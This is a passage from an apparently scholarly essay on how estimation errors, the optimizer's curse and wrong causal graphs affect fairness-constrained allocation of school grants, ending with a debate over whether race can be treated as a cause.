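The 2e results cover errors in the quantity that the optimiser maximises. An error in a fairness limit instead changes which policies the optimiser may consider, as in the earlier example of two schools. The housing-subsidy equation behind that example, which Kusner and colleagues published in 2018, shows how much such an error can cost:

Y = X + 100Z + 50ZM + U

Here Y is a person's ten-year income in thousands of dollars, X measures qualifications, and Z indicates who gets the subsidy. A majority-group recipient has a privilege of 50.

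Suppose there is one subsidy, two equally qualified people from different groups, and a privilege limit of 50. If the true coefficient on ZM is 55 but the analyst estimates 45, the majority-group member gets the subsidy even though that person's true privilege is 55, which is over the limit. If the true coefficient is 45 but the analyst estimates 55, the optimiser rejects that allocation even though it meets the limit. The other person gets the subsidy, and total income is $45,000 lower than it could have been.

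If the optimiser wrongly admits a policy, that policy's true privilege exceeds the limit by at most the estimation error. Wrongly excluding a policy can cause a large loss even when the error is tiny, because the loss depends on how good the next permitted policy is. For example, estimating a true privilege of 49.9 as 50.1 would cost almost $50,000.

If privilege estimates are accurate to within e, the analyst can solve the problem twice, with limits of τ − e and τ + e. The lower limit allows only policies that truly satisfy τ, and the higher limit allows all of them. If both runs select the same policy, errors in the privilege estimates don't affect the choice.

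The New York schools problem has many more chances for such errors. Its privilege limit amounts to 1,035 conditions, three for each of the 345 schools, and one wrong estimate can admit or exclude a list. Maximizing total benefit also tends to select a list close to the limit, where underestimating privilege is most likely to admit an unfair list.

### Why the chosen schools disappoint

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that we should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased, because choosing the highest estimate tends to select overestimated options.

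In their simplest example, three options each have a true value of zero, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard error of one. Each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so on average it overstates its option's value. This overstatement shrinks as the true values move apart, because errors then have less influence on which option has the highest estimate. The table gives the gap between neighbouring options and the overstatement in standard errors.

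| True gap | Chance of choosing the best | Expected overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

These corrected figures come from *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The original paper reported an overstatement of only 0.22 for a gap of one.

Overstatement is different from regret, because it is largest when the options are equally good and any choice has zero regret. When the gap is one standard error, the optimiser chooses wrongly 27% of the time and loses at least one standard error each time.

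Choosing the options with the highest estimates tends to overstate their benefit, especially when the optimiser has many options. Suppose a course would add 3 points to exam-taking at each of 490 schools, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard error of 2 points. The 100 highest estimates would overstate the average benefit by about 1.4 standard errors, so the forecast for those schools would be about 5.8 points. A tighter budget increases the overstatement. Choosing 25 schools out of 345 would overstate the average benefit by about 1.9 standard errors.

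The errors for different schools in the New York studies are not independent, because the schools share coefficients. Kusner and colleagues, for example, fitted three coefficients for the effect of calculus, one each for Black, Hispanic and white students. Even if calculus helped all three groups equally, one estimate would be highest by chance, and schools with many students from that group would be more likely to be chosen. If the three estimates were independent and equally noisy, the highest would be too high by 0.85 standard errors on average, as in the example with three options. An error in a shared coefficient can shift grants from one racial group to another, while an independent error at one school misdirects only one grant.

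### Small groups, shrinkage and sample splitting

Estimates for smaller groups are noisier because the standard error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people. Suppose about a quarter of students take the exams, and an analyst compares 100 students who have a calculus course with 100 who don't. The standard error of the difference is about 6 points, compared with 0.6 points if there are 10,000 students on each side. If the true effect is 3 points in both groups, 95% of estimates would fall between about −9 and 15 for the small group and between about 2 and 4 for the large one.

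A ranking by estimated effect will therefore tend to have small groups at the top and bottom, whatever the true effects are.

Dividing people into more groups requires more data. Casacuberta and Hardt use a standard bound in which estimating M group effects to within ρ, with probability 1 − δ, takes ln(2M/δ)/(2ρ²) people per group. For seven groups, an accuracy of 5 points and 95% confidence, that is about 1,130 people from each group, however small the group is. For 14 groups it is about 1,270 each, so the total rises from about 7,900 to 17,700. Bynum and colleagues advise choosing the model's variables to balance bias against variance, so that large errors from overfitting don't determine the intervention.

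Shrinkage reduces the noise by pulling each estimate towards the average of all groups, with a stronger pull on noisier estimates. If the true effects vary around an average m with variance v, and a group's estimate has a standard error of s, then

shrunken estimate = m + w × (estimate − m), where w = v / (v + s²)

Suppose the average effect is 3 points and the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point. A small group with an estimate of 9 and a standard error of 3 gets a weight of 0.1, so its estimate falls to 3.6. A large group with an estimate of 4.5 and a standard error of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.8, so its estimate falls only to 4.2 and it now ranks above the small group.

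If m and v are right and the errors are normal, shrunken estimates no longer overstate the chosen option on average. Smith and Winkler recommended a Bayesian adjustment of this kind. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes a second paper, published a year after theirs, that also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Patrick Kline and colleagues applied related methods of large-scale inference to noisy data from an audit study of large American employers, and identified with high confidence many of the companies that discriminate against Black applicants.

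Shrinkage can work against fairness. A small group that benefits unusually much will look nearly average, and may lose grants because it has too few people to estimate the benefit precisely. Shrinking group effects towards a common value also reduces the estimated difference between them, which is the quantity a privilege limit restricts. In the housing example, shrinking a correct estimate of 55 by a fifth would give 44, so a policy that breaks the limit of 50 would pass.

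Sample splitting is another way to avoid the overstatement. The analyst chooses the list using half of the data and estimates its benefit using the other half. Errors in the second half didn't influence the choice, so the choice doesn't inflate the new estimate. If all the schools are equally good, the chosen ones will on average show no advantage in the second half.

But splitting the data improves only the forecast, and using half the data to make the choice raises the standard errors behind it by about 40%. The analyst can recover some of this loss by swapping the halves and averaging the results. Interference is a further problem with schools, because neighbouring schools in different halves may share students, which makes their errors related.

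### When rough estimates are enough

However, choosing well can require much less accuracy than estimating every effect well. Suppose the smallest gain among schools in the ideal list is 6 points, and every estimate is accurate to within 1 point. Schools that would gain more than 8 points always get a grant, and schools that would gain less than 4 never do. Estimation errors can cause swaps between schools that would gain between 4 and 8 points, but each swap reduces the total gain by at most 2 points.

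Casacuberta and Hardt prove that, for many distributions of effects, reaching a fraction 1 − ε of the best possible benefit requires estimating effects only to within an error proportional to √ε, rather than ε. The required sample then grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². By their formulas, with effects spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a budget to treat a fifth of the units, getting within 1% of the best takes about one-fourteenth of the data required by the standard calculation, and getting within 5% takes about a third of the data that calculation requires.

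The result fails when many units are close enough to the cut-off for estimation errors to put them on the wrong side, but far enough apart for those mistakes to matter. An analyst can check for this by counting how many estimates lie near the cut-off. If there are too many, the agency can collect more data, or spend slightly more or less so that the cut-off falls where there are fewer units.

In five randomised trials from education, economic development, labour economics and healthcare, Casacuberta and Hardt found near-optimal allocations with even smaller samples than their theory required. The test probably overstates how well the method works, because they treated the estimates from each full trial as the truth and drew their smaller samples from the same data. The samples therefore share some of the full trial's errors. Their theory also leaves out interference and fairness limits, and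 assumes that the analyst can estimate each effect without bias.

*Observationally Informed Adaptive Causal Experimental Design* (2026) likewise says that decisions mainly require precision where the effect is close to the cut-off, which is zero when there is no budget. It scores a policy by the share of people who get the worse option, so a mistake that loses almost no benefit counts as much as a serious one. Regret weights mistakes by the benefit lost. Neither measure reflects who bears the mistakes. Grants to two schools near the cut-off may produce almost the same total benefit, but if the schools serve different racial groups, small errors can decide which group gets the grants even when regret is low.

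### What a larger sample guarantees

The 2e result also leads to guarantees for rules learned from data. Suppose a trial decides by coin toss who gets help, and the outcome is a yes or no. The analyst can estimate the value of any rule from the people whose assignment happened to match it. With n people and N candidate rules, standard probability bounds keep the error for every rule below

e = √(2 ln(2N/δ) / n)

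with probability at least 1 − δ, and regret is then at most 2e. Consider 40,000 people, about as many as in the 2018 experiment on financial-aid reminders. With 95% confidence, choosing among 1,000 rules gives a maximum regret of 4.6 percentage points. Choosing among 10³⁷ rules raises it only to about 13 points, because the number of rules enters through its logarithm. Quadrupling the sample halves the maximum.

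In 2018, Kitagawa and Tetenov proved a result of this kind for randomised trials. Their guarantee covers infinite families of rules and replaces the logarithm with d, a measure of how flexible the family is. Regret shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), and no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. In 2021, Athey and Wager obtained the same rate for observational data with a doubly robust method, which combines a model of the outcome with a model of who received help. The errors of the two models multiply, so the resulting error is small even when both models have moderate errors.

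These guarantees are often too loose to settle a particular decision. A maximum regret of 4.6 points is large when reminding every student in the 2017 experiment raised filing by about 6 points. The guarantees also limit regret only relative to the best rule in the same family, so an agency that allows only very simple rules may have low regret and still miss most of the possible benefit.

The guarantee for observational data also requires no hidden confounding. In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) list Athey and Wager's method among those that make this assumption, and warn that the policies these methods learn can be harmful when the assumption is false.

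### When the best estimate gives a worse decision

Even with unlimited data, the most accurate estimate of an effect may not give the best decision. A common practice is to estimate each person's effect and help everyone whose estimate is positive. Frauen, Melnychuk and colleagues (2025) showed in *Treatment effect estimation for optimal decision-making* that this can fail to give the best decisions when the model is too simple to match the true effects.

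For example, suppose schools fall into three equally common types, where few, some or most students know algebra. A calculus course changes exam-taking by −6, 1 and 2 points. The drop at the first type might happen because the course takes a teacher away from more basic classes. If the analyst has to use a straight line, the best fit by squared error predicts −5, −1 and 3, so the middle schools don't get the course, although it would help them. A line that is 2 points higher predicts −3, 1 and 5. Its squared error is three times as large, but it leads to the right decision for all three types.

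The best-fitting line gives worse decisions because it minimizes squared error across all schools, including those where the decision is already clear. Frauen and colleagues prove that this can happen with a neural network of any fixed size. For some pattern of true effects, the network's most accurate approximation gives worse decisions than another approximation by the same network. The theorem doesn't establish how often such patterns occur in practice. The problem disappears if the model can represent the true effects exactly. But analysts often restrict a model to make it fairer, smoother or easier to interpret, so the problem is a particular concern for fairness-driven policies.

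Frauen and colleagues propose training the model on a weighted mix of two goals, accurate effect estimates and good decisions. They tested this on data from an email marketing campaign with 64,000 customers. Deciding by the standard estimates improved the response by 19.8% over the policy that had generated the data. Putting almost all the weight on decisions improved it by 24.5%, and a weight of only 0.2 improved it by 23.6%. The best version did about 4% better than the standard estimates, a modest gain given how much the standard method's results varied over five runs. They expect no improvement over the standard estimates when the model is unrestricted.

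## How does a wrong causal graph change the choice?

A causal graph determines which variables go into each equation, so a wrong arrow can distort a predicted effect no matter how much data the analyst has. The analyst can leave out a real arrow, add one that doesn't exist or draw one backwards. Zhang, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) note in *Active Learning for Optimal Intervention Design in Causal Models* that every wrong graph is some combination of these errors.

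### Missing, extra and reversed arrows

In the schools equations given earlier, an extra unit of advanced teaching C adds 1 to exam-taking Y, and an extra unit of neighbourhood wealth W adds 6 (5 directly and 1 through teaching). Suppose the city could either pay for more teaching or give cash to families, and a unit of wealth costs four times as much as a unit of teaching. For the price of one unit of teaching, cash grants add 1.5 to Y and teaching adds 1, so cash grants are the better choice.

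The table shows what an analyst with unlimited records of every variable would predict after making one error in the graph. Building age is recorded but has no effect on exam-taking.

| Error in the graph | Predicted effect of teaching | Predicted effect of wealth | City's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 | Cash grants |
| Extra arrow from building age to Y | 1 | 6 | Cash grants |
| Missing arrow from W to C | 1 | 5 | Cash grants |
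| Missing arrow from C to Y | 0 | 6 | Cash grants |
| Missing arrow from W to Y | 3.5 | 3.5 | Teaching |
| Arrow from C to W instead of W to C | 3.5 | 5 | Teaching |
| Arrow from Y to C instead of C to Y | 0 | 6 | Cash grants |

Two of the six errors lead the city to choose teaching, with a regret of 0.5 for each unit of teaching it buys. In both cases, the analyst credits teaching with 2.5 units of exam-taking that come from wealth. The other four errors do no harm, partly because of the prices in this example. If wealth cost eight times as much as teaching, teaching would be the better choice, and the two graphs with no arrow from teaching to exam-taking would instead lead the city to choose wrongly.

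Leaving out an arrow from a cause to an outcome sets that cause's direct effect to zero. It can also bias the estimates for the remaining causes, because they pick up the influence of the omitted cause if they are correlated with it. Peng, Zhang and Mitra (2024), in *Asymmetric Graph Error Control with Low Complexity in Causal Bandits*, derive this bias for linear models. With one remaining cause, it is

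bias = (direct effect of the omitted cause) × (slope of the omitted cause on the remaining one)

Schools with one more unit of teaching have half a unit more wealth on average. If the graph omits the arrow from wealth to exam-taking, the estimated effect of teaching is therefore biased by 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, and a larger sample does not reduce this bias.

Peng and colleagues also prove that if extra arrows are the only errors, the estimates are correct on average. If an analyst adds building age to the equation, its estimated coefficient will approach zero as the sample grows. But the estimated effect of teaching becomes less precise if building age is correlated with teaching among equally wealthy schools. A correlation of ρ multiplies the variance of that estimate by 1/(1 − ρ²), so with a correlation of 0.7, the analyst needs about twice as much data for the same precision.

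This proof requires that the extra cause is not really an effect of the outcome. Causal graphs can't contain loops, so the requirement holds whenever the analyst's graph includes every real arrow. It can fail when the analyst reverses an arrow, because the reversal removes a real cause from one equation and adds an effect to another as a cause. For example, an analyst who reverses the arrow from teaching to exam-taking will use exam-taking to explain teaching, and will conclude that more teaching would change nothing.

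If there is hidden confounding, an extra arrow can do more harm than reducing precision. Suppose an unrecorded factor, such as ambition, affects both tutoring and exam-taking, but the city allocated tutoring places by lottery. The lottery affects exam-taking only through tutoring, which makes it what statisticians call an instrument, and the analyst can use it to put bounds on the effect of tutoring. If the graph has an extra arrow from the lottery to exam-taking, the analyst can no longer use the lottery in this way.

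*Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) gives an example with two instruments. Under the correct graph, the widest bounds on the effect were 0.01 and 0.41, so the treatment helped. Wrongly adding an arrow from one instrument to the outcome widened the bounds to −0.23 and 0.59, and adding arrows from both instruments widened them to −0.35 and 0.67. These wider bounds are still valid because they contain the correct ones, but they might lead a cautious city to reject a programme that works. More data of the same kind would not help much, because most of the extra width comes from the hidden factor.

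### Equivalent graphs

Data can reveal some errors in a graph. If the analyst leaves out the arrow from wealth to exam-taking, the graph implies that the two are unrelated among schools with the same amount of teaching. Enough records would show that they are related, but more data would not correct the estimates from the wrong graph.

Reversing the arrow between wealth and teaching leaves no such trace, because every pair of the three variables is connected in both versions of the graph, so neither version implies a conditional independence that the analyst could test. The two versions are equivalent. When there are no hidden variables, two graphs are equivalent if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, which are places where arrows from two unconnected variables meet.

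Suppose an analyst has records of students' tutoring, grades and exam-taking, each standardised to have a variance of one. Tutoring and grades have a correlation of 0.6, and one more unit of grades raises exam-taking by 0.5. Two graphs are compatible with these facts:

- tutoring → grades → exam-taking
- tutoring ← grades → exam-taking

In one graph, tutoring improves grades. In the other, good grades lead to tutoring, perhaps because the programme admits students on merit, and tutoring has no effect on grades. Both graphs imply that tutoring and exam-taking have an overall correlation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 but are unrelated among students with the same grades. If the equations are linear and the unobserved factors are normally distributed, means and correlations describe the standardised data completely, so the best-fitting versions of the two graphs fit any dataset equally well, however large.

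If tutoring causes grades, one more unit of tutoring raises exam-taking by 0.30. If grades cause tutoring, the extra unit has no effect. Suppose the city could spend the same money on a counselling programme that would raise exam-taking by 0.15. Tutoring is then the better choice only if tutoring causes grades. The regret from choosing wrongly is 0.15 in either case.

Some algorithms that learn graphs from data return only one of the equivalent graphs. The direction of the arrow between tutoring and grades is then arbitrary, and so is the choice between tutoring and counselling unless the city considers both graphs.

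Other kinds of information could settle the direction. If the city assigned tutoring by lottery, the winners would get better grades only if tutoring improves grades. Dates can help too, because tutoring can't have caused grades that students received before it began.

Some differences between graphs don't affect the choice. In *AgentCBO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study Bayesian optimisation, which uses the result of each experiment to choose the next. They call two graphs routing-equivalent if both give the optimiser the same candidate interventions and the same initial predictions of their effects. Other things being equal, the optimiser will then make the same next choice with either graph.

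Neither kind of equivalence implies the other. The two tutoring graphs are equivalent but not routing-equivalent, because tutoring has a path to exam-taking in only one of them. Adding an arrow from tutoring to students' television time would change which independences the graph implies, but not the predicted effects on exam-taking if television doesn't affect exam-taking.

Wei and colleagues also prove a result much like the earlier one about a lead of twice the error. Suppose the optimiser scores each candidate set of variables to intervene on by its expected improvement divided by its cost. If two graphs give the same candidates, and switching graphs changes each score by at most η, then the set that scores highest with one graph scores within 2η of the best with the other. If the best set leads the next best by more than 2η, the optimiser picks the same set with either graph. The same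 reasoning gives no guarantee in the tutoring example, because switching graphs changes the predicted effect of tutoring by 0.30 and the lead is only 0.15.

### Mediators, descendants and neighbours

Some arrows do not affect a policy's predicted benefit but determine whether the policy counts as fair. Suppose exam-taking is 12 points higher at majority-white schools than at majority-Black schools, but only 4 points higher among schools in areas with the same house prices. The privilege of a majority-white school is then 12 points if race affects house prices, but 4 points if house prices affect a school's racial makeup.

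If a school's racial make-up affects local house prices, for example because some buyers avoid the area, prices are a mediator: race affects exam-taking partly through them. The school's privilege is then the full 12 points. If prices instead determine who can afford to live near the school, they are a confounder, and the privilege is only 4 points. Under the mediator graph, no list of grants meets a limit of 8 points unless some grant would reduce the school's privilege. Under the confounder graph, any grant that adds less than 4 points of privilege meets the limit.

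The optimiser's objective is the same under both graphs because it uses each school's actual racial make-up and local house prices. The data can't be used to determine the direction of influence either, since race, house prices and exam-taking are all connected and the two graphs are equivalent. The influence probably runs both ways over time, which a graph without loops can represent only with separate variables for different years.

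Nabi and colleagues' method of constraining unfair paths also depends on this arrow, because there is a path through house prices only if race affects them. Bynum and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the gap between groups, which is 12 points regardless of the arrow's direction.

Kusner and colleagues' method requires the analyst to list the descendants of race and leave them out of the model used to calculate privilege. Suppose a school's racial make-up gives it an advantage of 3 points directly and 2 points through its number of counsellors, and the limit on privilege is 4 points. An analyst who omits the arrow from race to counsellors will keep counsellors in the privilege model and hold their number fixed. The calculated privilege will be 3 points, so the optimiser can choose a policy under which the true privilege is 5.

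Wrongly listing a variable as a descendant of race can also cause bias. If house prices are really a confounder and the analyst leaves them out of the privilege model, the coefficient on race absorbs their effect and privilege appears to be 12 points instead of 4. Extra arrows were mostly harmless in the earlier equations because they added a variable to a regression, but in this method an extra arrow from race removes a variable that the analyst may need to adjust for.

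Arrows between neighbouring schools affect both the benefit and the fairness of the city's choice. Suppose the city can fund a course at one of two schools of equal size. Funding it at an isolated school would raise exam-taking there by 5 points. Funding it at a majority-Black school would raise exam-taking by 4 points there and by 3 points at a nearby, mostly white school of the same size. If the graph has no arrows between schools, the city will fund the isolated school and gain 5 points in total instead of 7.

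Leaving out these arrows also makes the course at the majority-Black school look fairer than it is. The city would expect the course to narrow the gap with the neighbouring school by 4 points, but it would narrow the gap by only 1. The city could also miss that the neighbouring school's gain puts that school over the privilege limit.

If the analyst estimated each spillover separately, extra arrows between schools would mainly make the estimates less precise. But Kusner and colleagues' equation uses the same coefficients for a school's own course and for a neighbour's, and scales the effect by distance. Even if students don't travel to other schools, the fitted equation will predict that they benefit from courses nearby, because that spillover can be zero only if the effect of a school's own course is also zero.

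### Experiments with wrong graphs

Zhang and colleagues tested all three kinds of error in simulated linear systems of five variables. They gave the learner a graph containing errors, and it had to find an intervention that would move the variables' averages to a target. In each of ten rounds, it chose an intervention, observed the result and updated its estimates. The researchers repeated this for ten sets of effect sizes and compared several methods of choosing the interventions.

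Every method ended further from the target as more arrows in the graph were missing or reversed, while extra arrows did relatively little harm. The ranking of the methods stayed mostly the same, so a better way of choosing experiments still helped but did not make up for a wrong graph.

A missing arrow can lead a learner to choose the wrong intervention. Suppose the target is one more unit of both grades and exam-taking, and a unit of grades raises exam-taking by 0.5. The best plan is to raise grades by one unit and exam-taking directly by 0.5. A learner whose graph has no arrow from grades to exam-taking will raise both directly by a full unit, so exam-taking will rise by 1.5. A learner with an extra arrow will eventually estimate its effect as zero and choose the right amounts.

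The experiment probably overstates how much graph errors would harm a policy with a single outcome. Its target covered all five variables, so almost any wrong arrow could matter. If a policy aims only to raise exam-taking, errors in parts of the graph that don't lead to exam-taking are harmless.

*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) also argues that a learner can recover from an extra arrow but not from a missing one, and that a missing arrow therefore keeps the learner's prediction error from falling below a certain level. The argument is theoretical, because an experiment meant to measure the damage ran out of memory before finishing.

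Peng and colleagues studied a single outcome in a causal bandit problem, where an optimiser repeatedly chooses an intervention to collect as much reward as possible. In 100 simulated random linear systems, the error in the predicted reward fell steadily as data accumulated when the learned graph contained every real arrow, but not when at least one was missing. The error was 62.8% lower on average when no arrows were missing. Some of that difference may have another cause, since an algorithm is more likely to miss arrows in systems that are hard to learn anyway.

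Because of this asymmetry, their algorithm starts with every possible arrow and removes them one at a time until the graph has no loops. It found 99.6% of the real arrows, compared with 92.7% for GOLEM and 93.8% for DAGMA, two standard algorithms. The researchers then ran optimisers with different knowledge of the graph for 1,500 rounds on systems of ten variables.

| What the optimiser used | How often it chose the best intervention |
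|---|---|
| No graph | 47.2% |
| Graph learned by GOLEM | 71.0% |
| Graph learned by Peng and colleagues' algorithm | 79.0% |
| True graph | 94.2% |

GOLEM's graphs were close to the true ones, measured by the number of wrong arrows. But a single missing arrow can cut off an intervention's path to the reward, so the number of errors is a poor guide to how well an optimiser will choose interventions. The comparison does not isolate the effect of missing arrows, because the GOLEM version spent its first 600 rounds learning the graph before it tried to collect rewards.

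A graph can also become wrong because the world changes. In another test, Peng and colleagues changed some of the causal relationships after 1,000 rounds and again after 2,000. An optimiser that started with the true graph but did not account for the changes chose the best intervention 32.6% of the time, probably mostly before the first change. A version of their algorithm that checked for changes and relearned the affected parts of the graph did so 63.8% of the time.

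Huang, Le and colleagues (2026) got less clear results from a benchmark in *Causal Bayesian Optimization*. They gave several optimisers graphs with one arrow added, deleted or reversed. In a separate test, they left out a common cause of other variables. They scored each optimiser from 0 to 1 on how good an intervention it found and how early. The table shows the scores of the original causal Bayesian optimisation method after 100 trials, with standard errors from 20 runs. Healthcare and Epidemiology are modelled on medical problems, and Chain-hard is an artificial system.

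| Task | Correct graph | One arrow reversed | Common cause left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 0.510 ± 0.035 | 0.561 ± 0.004 | 0.543 ± 0.012 |
| Chain-hard | 0.814 ± 0.128 | 0.874 ± 0.051 | 0.695 ± 0.106 |
| Epidemiology | 0.563 ± 0.038 | 0.533 ± 0.134 | 0.546 ± 0.116 |

The wrong graph led to a higher score in three of the six comparisons, but no difference was large compared with the standard errors. Huang and colleagues describe the arrow tests as an illustrative pilot and don't take the higher scores as evidence that such errors are harmless. They suggest that a wrong graph can improve a short search by accident, for instance by weakening an overconfident initial prediction or changing which interventions the optimiser tries.

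This method takes its candidate interventions and initial predictions from the graph, but then learns each intervention's effect directly from its trials, which may also explain why the errors did so little damage. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, every prediction depended on the graph, so a missing arrow continued to distort the predictions after each new result.

A city depends on the graph even more when it fits a model to old records and funds 25 schools in a single round, because it makes its whole choice before it sees any results. If the correct graph shows that the records can't determine an effect, the city at least knows that the effect is uncertain. Huang and colleagues point out that a wrong graph can instead produce a biased prediction that looks reliable.

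## Why can a model fit its data well and still give bad advice?

In New York City and Denver, schools with more white students tend to have higher performance ratings. Angrist, Hull and colleagues (2024), in *Race and the Mismeasure of School Quality*, tested whether those schools also teach better. Both cities assign students to schools in ways that let the researchers mimic a randomised trial, according to MIT News. They found that a school's value added, meaning its causal effect on students' achievement, was essentially unrelated to white enrolment. The ratings differed mainly because the schools enrolled different students.

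A rating like this can still predict next year's results well, because next year's students will be much like this year's. But it becomes misleading when someone acts on it. Blueprint Labs, an economics research group at MIT, points out that officials may close a low-rated school or put it under state supervision. The group also built a rating that is uncorrelated with race and predicts school quality as well as conventional ratings of students' progress do.

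The fitted effect of a calculus course could be wrong for the same reason. *Breaking Ties* (2021) reports especially large achievement gaps between A-graded New York high schools that screen applicants and those that admit by lottery. The gaps are probably this large because the screened schools select students by test scores. If screened schools are also more likely to teach calculus, the effect of calculus estimated from school records will include some of the effect of screening.

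### What each kind of evidence can test

An analyst can use held-out data to test whether a model predicts exam-taking at schools that were not used to fit it. This exposes overfitting, but the held-out schools also chose whether to teach calculus, so any confounding is the same in both sets of schools. A randomised trial removes the confounding by assigning courses by lottery, and it estimates the average effect of the course on the schools in the trial.

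The same average effect can come from very different effects on individual students. Suppose a trial finds that a calculus course raises exam-taking from 40% to 50%. The course may have persuaded 10% of students to take the exams and put nobody off, or it may have persuaded 50% and put off 40%. Researchers couldn't tell which happened from the results, because they can't observe the same student both with and without the course.

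Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even a randomised trial can't test the general form of a privilege limit, because that form depends on the exact structural equations.

For example, suppose majority-white schools have 3 + U counsellors, where U varies symmetrically between −2 and 2. With a majority-Black student body, the same school might have 2 + U counsellors, or it might have 2 − U. Even if racial make-up could be assigned at random, an experiment couldn't show which equation is right, because both give an average of 2 counsellors with the same spread. But a majority-white school with 5 counsellors has U = 2, so with a majority-Black student body it would have 4 counsellors if the equation is 2 + U and none if it is 2 − U. If each counsellor adds a point to exam-taking, the school's privilege through counsellors is 1 point under the first equation and 5 under the second, so it would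 exceed a limit of 4 points only under the second.

Leaving counsellors out of the privilege model avoids this problem by changing what the model estimates. It then estimates an average over majority-white schools with the same remaining features, which comes to 1 point under either equation. An experiment could check this, but that average may be far from the true value for a particular school.

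Kusner and colleagues say that experiments could in principle estimate the objective too. Grants to neighbouring schools affect a school's exam-taking, so a trial would have to vary the pattern of grants within each neighbourhood as well as compare funded schools with unfunded ones.

### Imagined schools far from the data

The privilege limit compares each school with imagined single-race versions of itself. If no real school looks like these versions, the fitted equation must extrapolate far beyond the schools it was fitted to. Testing the equation on held-out schools can't show whether its predictions for single-race schools are wrong, because the held-out schools are about as mixed as the ones used for fitting.

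The uncertainty grows with the distance from the data. If an analyst fits a straight line to predict exam-taking from one group's share of students, the standard error of expected exam-taking at a share r is

σ √(1/n + (r − m)² / (n s²))

where n is the number of schools, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's share, and σ is the spread of schools around the line. Suppose there are 490 schools, the group averages 1% of students with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and σ is 10 points. At a school where the group makes up 2% of students, the standard error is about 0.6 points. At an imagined school where it makes up all of them, the standard error is about 45 points.

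Even that figure depends on the relation being a straight line. Suppose the true equation also contains a term of −50r², measured in points. When the share r is 2%, the term lowers exam-taking by 0.02 points, which is too little for any held-out test to detect. When the share is 100%, it lowers exam-taking by 50 points.

These errors also tend to exaggerate privilege, because a school's lowest single-race prediction determines its largest privilege, and noise has probably pushed that prediction down. This may explain much of the 56.7-point limit that Bynum and colleagues had to use with seven racial categories.

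An analyst can check for this problem by counting the real schools close to each imagined one. If there are none, the analyst would have better evidence for a comparison with the most extreme make-up that actually occurs, say 60% of students from one group. That comparison would measure the effect of a smaller change, so the city would have to reconsider what limit is reasonable.

### Can race be a separate cause?

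Using records from more varied schools would reduce the extrapolation problem, but it would not resolve the objection that race and sex are not causes that anyone could change while leaving everything else the same.

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) criticise modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph represents a mechanism one could alter without altering the others. They consider a graph in which being Catholic causes people to attend Sunday Mass. If modularity held, all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue, and "Catholic" would keep its meaning and its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that Mass is part of what makes the religion what it is, a relation they call constitutive. An individual Catholic can skip Mass without changing this relation, because it concerns what the category means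 in society.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex, using a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. This gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. A causal analysis would separate the direct effect of sex on admission from its effect through the choice of department. They object that the association of maths with men is part of what sex means socially, so holding the department fixed does not isolate the effect of sex.

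Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theory of race would make sense of a counterfactual that changes a person's race. People who deny that races exist can't use it. Social constructivists hold that history and power relations make race what it is, so they have trouble changing a person's race while holding those fixed. Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that calculating the counterfactual may require treating race as a biological trait, a view they consider scientifically outdated.

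In a 2017 paper, Kusner and co-authors defended treating race as a cause by noting that experimenters can vary how people perceive someone's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that an experimenter still has to specify what race is before measuring the effect of perceiving it.

Still, perception experiments can answer some narrower questions. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which employers called back 50% more applicants with white-sounding names than with Black-sounding names. A similar experiment could test whether officials treat grant applications differently because of a school's racial make-up, but not how many students would take the exams if that make-up had been different for decades, which is closer to what a privilege limit requires.

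Mossé and colleagues defend race as a cause by describing it at two levels. In their example, a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object, and we can correctly say that it pecked because the object was crimson and also because it was red. They similarly treat race as a summary of more detailed natural and social features. Changing someone's race means changing some of those features, and race is a cause if this changes the outcome. The summary can be approximate, as long as almost all the detailed changes that count as a change of race have about the same effect.

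This condition seems hard to meet for schools. In the earlier house-price example, a majority-white school's privilege was 12 points or 4, depending on the direction of an arrow in the causal model. Historical records might help settle that direction, but the answer also depends on what counts as race. The school's privilege is 12 points if living in an expensive area is part of what being white means in that city, and may be as low as 4 if it isn't. Mossé and colleagues accept that such questions require normative judgements.

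I think the objection therefore succeeds against an unexplained privilege figure, though not against every causal claim about race.

 Before anyone can test or use such a figure, the analyst has to state what changes along with race.

### Grouping people without a counterfactual

Bynum and colleagues avoid this debate by using race only to group people, without assuming that people in a group share any trait. A trial with enough students from each group could test the predicted effect of the grants on each group.

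The equations use each school's racial proportions as predictors, which is a problem if the grants change those proportions. For example, a new calculus course might attract students from other parts of the city. The coefficients on the proportions describe associations in past records, so they may not predict what happens after such a shift.

What counts as race can also affect how the analyst draws the graph. Bynum and colleagues advise against including two features that help define the same category, because neither is simply a cause of the other. Under this advice, an analyst who thinks that family wealth and neighbourhood both help define race could include only one of them in the graph, although both may confound the effect of calculus. The analyst could still use the other feature as a predictor, but the graph would not show whether adjusting for it is correct.

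Grouping people also doesn't show how much of the gap between groups is unfair. Bynum and colleagues state that minimising the difference in rates assumes every group wants the outcome equally, so that a lower rate reflects a lack of access. If part of the gap exists because some students prefer careers that don't require college, the optimiser will use grants to close that part too.

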